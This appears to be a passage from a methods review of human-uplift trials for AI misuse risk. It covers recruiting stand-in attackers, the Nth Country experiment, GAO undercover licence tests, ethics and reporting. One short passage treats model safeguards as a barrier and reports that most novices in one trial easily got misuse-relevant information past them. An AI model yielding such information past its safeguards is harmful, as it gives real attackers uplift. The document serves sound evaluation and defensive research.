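Longer trials are expensive. Paying 153 people for the 156 hours of Hong and colleagues' trial would cost about 670,000 dollars at 28 dollars an hour, the rate in one of the novice trials. If each person worked 20 hours a week for two years, wages would come to 8.9 million dollars, and the models would be obsolete before the trial ended. Researchers could instead let participants decide when to stop, and pay for extra months only for those who continue. This would show how uplift changes among persistent volunteers, but their reasons for continuing would still differ from an attacker's.

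A study that gives participants extra time also needs a control group that gets the same time without the model. Gupta and colleagues' second session had no such group, so the improvement combines the model's help with the benefit of four more hours and a second look at the plan.

Paying participants for success is easy to arrange, but the evidence on incentives suggests it would change skilled work only modestly. It also gives people in the control group a reason to use AI secretly. A bonus is most useful when researchers suspect bored participants are giving up.

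### Professional testers in the Tularosa study

In computer security, professional penetration testers, also called "red teamers", are an unusually good proxy for real attackers. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) recruited 132 of them through companies in several US states for *The Tularosa Study*, which tested whether decoys, or fake machines on a network, hinder an attacker. The study did not involve AI, but it faced the same problem of finding people to stand in for attackers.

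The researchers rejected students because they lack the experience and outlook of sophisticated attackers. They also considered decoys connected to the open internet. These attract real attackers, but researchers can't control who attacks them or interview the attackers afterwards.

Each tester worked alone for two days, on a different version of a simulated company network each day. The network had 50 real machines, and the researchers varied whether it also had 50 decoys and whether they warned testers about possible deception. On the first day, testers who faced decoys were more convinced that someone was deceiving them (3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.2 without decoys). *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) later reported that decoys slowed and confused experienced testers.

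The researchers found no significant difference between the testers and undergraduates on tests of abstract reasoning or working memory. This suggests that professionals mainly add experience to a study, not greater general ability. The testers were also more conscientious and more agreeable than a large sample of internet users, and agreeableness includes a tendency to trust and comply. People paid to break into networks with the owner's permission may therefore differ in character from people who do it without permission.

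Several compromises made the study less realistic. Testers usually work in groups of two or three for one or two weeks, but because the researchers wanted a large sample, they could allow only one day per network. Real attackers decide how long to continue. The simulated network had no real users, and testers could not bring costly or proprietary tools.

The researchers also left out "flags", the hidden items that players collect in hacking competitions, because they feared flags would create the wrong kind of motivation. Without flags, some testers didn't know when they had finished. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results apply to other people who carry out attacks.

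Professional testers are a much better match than students for experienced criminals or state hackers. They are a poor match for beginners, because their success rate would overstate how often beginners succeed. In biology, nobody rehearses attacks for a living. Working biologists have some of the relevant skills, but they have not practised avoiding suppliers' checks or the police.

### The Nth Country Experiment

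The best-known attempt to test a weapons threat with stand-ins took place at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California. In the early 1960s, officials worried about which country would build a nuclear weapon next, the "Nth country". According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory set out to test whether a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons, could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone.

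According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, Livermore gave the task in spring 1964 to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The participants could use published literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The experiment was due to last a year but ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of their design.

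Whether they succeeded is less certain than popular accounts suggest. In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein (2012) points out that censors removed the parts of the report that would settle the question. In the surviving fragments, the laboratory's reviewers doubted that the physicists could be so confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein found no evidence of success beyond a remark Dobson remembered decades later. Documents the Archive has since published give somewhat more support to the view that they succeeded. In one, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report told officials that the experiment had succeeded, but censors removed the details that would show what he meant.

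If he was right, the experiment shows that a very able small team could get a long way with open sources, but not that most physicists could. The same designer said that the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it. Only one team was tested, and even if just one such team in twenty could do the work, there would be a 5 per cent chance of that team succeeding. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it measured capability but not uplift from any particular source of help.

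The physicists' motives had an unplanned effect on the result. They chose a harder approach than they needed to, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers called this a logical choice for a scientist but noted that a government might care more about quick results. The experiment may therefore overestimate how long a determined state would take.

The experiment could not show whether a country would want a weapon or could get the materials. According to the report, a plant to make the material would cost about 60 million dollars, plus 10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The physicists worked in a government laboratory with security clearances, whereas a real programme would have had to hide from foreign intelligence agencies. Wellerstein adds that the experiment concerned states, so it is weak evidence about terrorists, who have different aims and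 far fewer resources.

### Testing a barrier instead of a person

A study of a barrier measures how an office, a company or a piece of software responds to a request. The tester's motive matters much less in such a study, because an official sees only the application.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has run such tests on controls over dangerous radioactive materials. For *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for licences. Officials refused two applications after visiting the premises but granted the third because one official accepted the investigators' assurances without enough scrutiny. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used forged licences to buy material from two suppliers, then refused delivery so that it would be returned safely.

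These results don't depend on whether the investigators resemble terrorists. A single success proves that someone can get through. Refusals are weaker evidence that a barrier works, since two refusals in three attempts are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 9 to 99 per cent. If the true rate were two in three, an attacker who made three separate attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting through at least once, unless a refusal alerted the authorities.

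The result still depends on the tester's skill. GAO's investigators had money, experience and no fear of prison, so a nervous amateur might do worse. But they didn't try to make their empty premises look like a working business, so a more thorough attacker might do better. Getting past one barrier also doesn't show that someone could use what they obtained.

The same approach can work for biology. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's plan to have specialists submit test orders to companies that make DNA. Researchers could also use barriers to measure uplift directly. With the agreement of those in charge, they could randomly decide whether testers prepare each application with or without AI, then compare how many of each kind get through.

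A model's safeguards are a barrier too. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. These novices had no malicious aim, so more determined users would probably find it at least as easy, unless their requests looked more suspicious.

### Choosing abler people on purpose

Some researchers deliberately recruit people who are more capable than the attackers they are concerned about. If these participants fail, weaker attackers should fail too. The study can therefore give a cautious upper estimate of the attackers' success rate without participants who match them perfectly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that this can also happen when practical constraints limit recruitment to AI company staff or people with security clearances, who may have more technical skill or knowledge than many threat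 actors.

Even when experts' success rate is a safe upper limit for novices' success rate, experts' uplift is often not a safe upper limit for novices' uplift. Suppose AI raises experts' success rate from 90 to 95 per cent and novices' from 10 to 40 per cent. Experts gain 5 points and novices gain 30, so a developer who tested only experts would conclude that the model adds little danger.

Even an upper estimate of the success rate can be too low for several reasons:

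- **The participants have the wrong skills.** A programmer at an AI company may use a model expertly but be clumsy in a laboratory.
- **The attacker has better conditions.** More time, better equipment or an insider's legitimate access can outweigh a difference in ability.
- **The participants use the model badly.** Models alone often beat the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, so researchers should also test the model without a human.
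- **The sample is small.** If 26 per cent of such people could succeed, a group of ten would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no successes.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that misuse research should focus on the worst-case uplift for determined attackers, not the average improvement for typical users. That is the right concern, but a trial can't identify the person who gained most, because nobody does the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers can report the average uplift at each skill level and the best results in each group, though the best performer with AI may have been the best performer anyway.

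### Ethical limits on realism

The most realistic trial would teach people to do something dangerous, and they would keep the skill afterwards. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the task must stay safe even if a novice makes any likely mistake, and someone must watch participants at all times. They also recommend a formal ethics review even where the law doesn't require one. These precautions make the study safer, but constant supervision removes the need for secrecy and the danger that an attacker would face.

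Researchers should vet people before giving them access to models without safeguards or to sensitive material. Vetting makes a sample less like real attackers, since it aims to exclude anyone who might be one, but it is still worth doing. A study would gain very little from including one person with violent intentions, and the harm could be enormous.

Withholding results is harder to get right. GAO published its main findings from 2022 but put further details of its undercover work in a restricted version. That was sensible, since GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open in March 2026. The Nth Country Experiment withheld more, and almost 60 years later outsiders still can't judge its main result, though people continue to cite it. Where researchers must withhold technical details, they can let independent reviewers with the right clearance check the conclusions. They have little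 excuse for leaving out information about who took part, because it is rarely dangerous.

### What a report should state about its sample

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to show how closely the people they recruited match the target population, overall and in each group. STREAM's provisional advice adds details that matter for chemical and biological studies. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats documentation as a stage of the research in its own right. For misuse studies, the most useful items are these:

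| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The target actor's skill, money, time and organisation | To judge whether the sample suits the question |
| How researchers found, paid and vetted participants | To see who was unlikely to take part |
| Numbers screened, enrolled, finished and analysed, with reasons for exclusions | To spot selection along the way |
| Education, relevant experience and practice with AI, for each group | To compare studies that all say "novice" |
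| Whether participants worked alone or already knew each other | To judge teamwork and possible cheating |
| Success rates with and without AI, and uplift at each skill level, with margins of error | To keep capability apart from the effect of AI |
| Attackers and conditions the result does not cover | To prevent overconfident use |

The guidelines also suggest stating the main finding in a sentence that names the population, the comparison and the limits. For Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, it might read: "Among 153 adults in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, access to AI models from mid-2025 changed the success rate over eight weeks by an estimated 13.6 percentage points compared with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval about −2 to 29). The result does not cover trained biologists, organised groups or people who must obtain their own supplies in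 secret."
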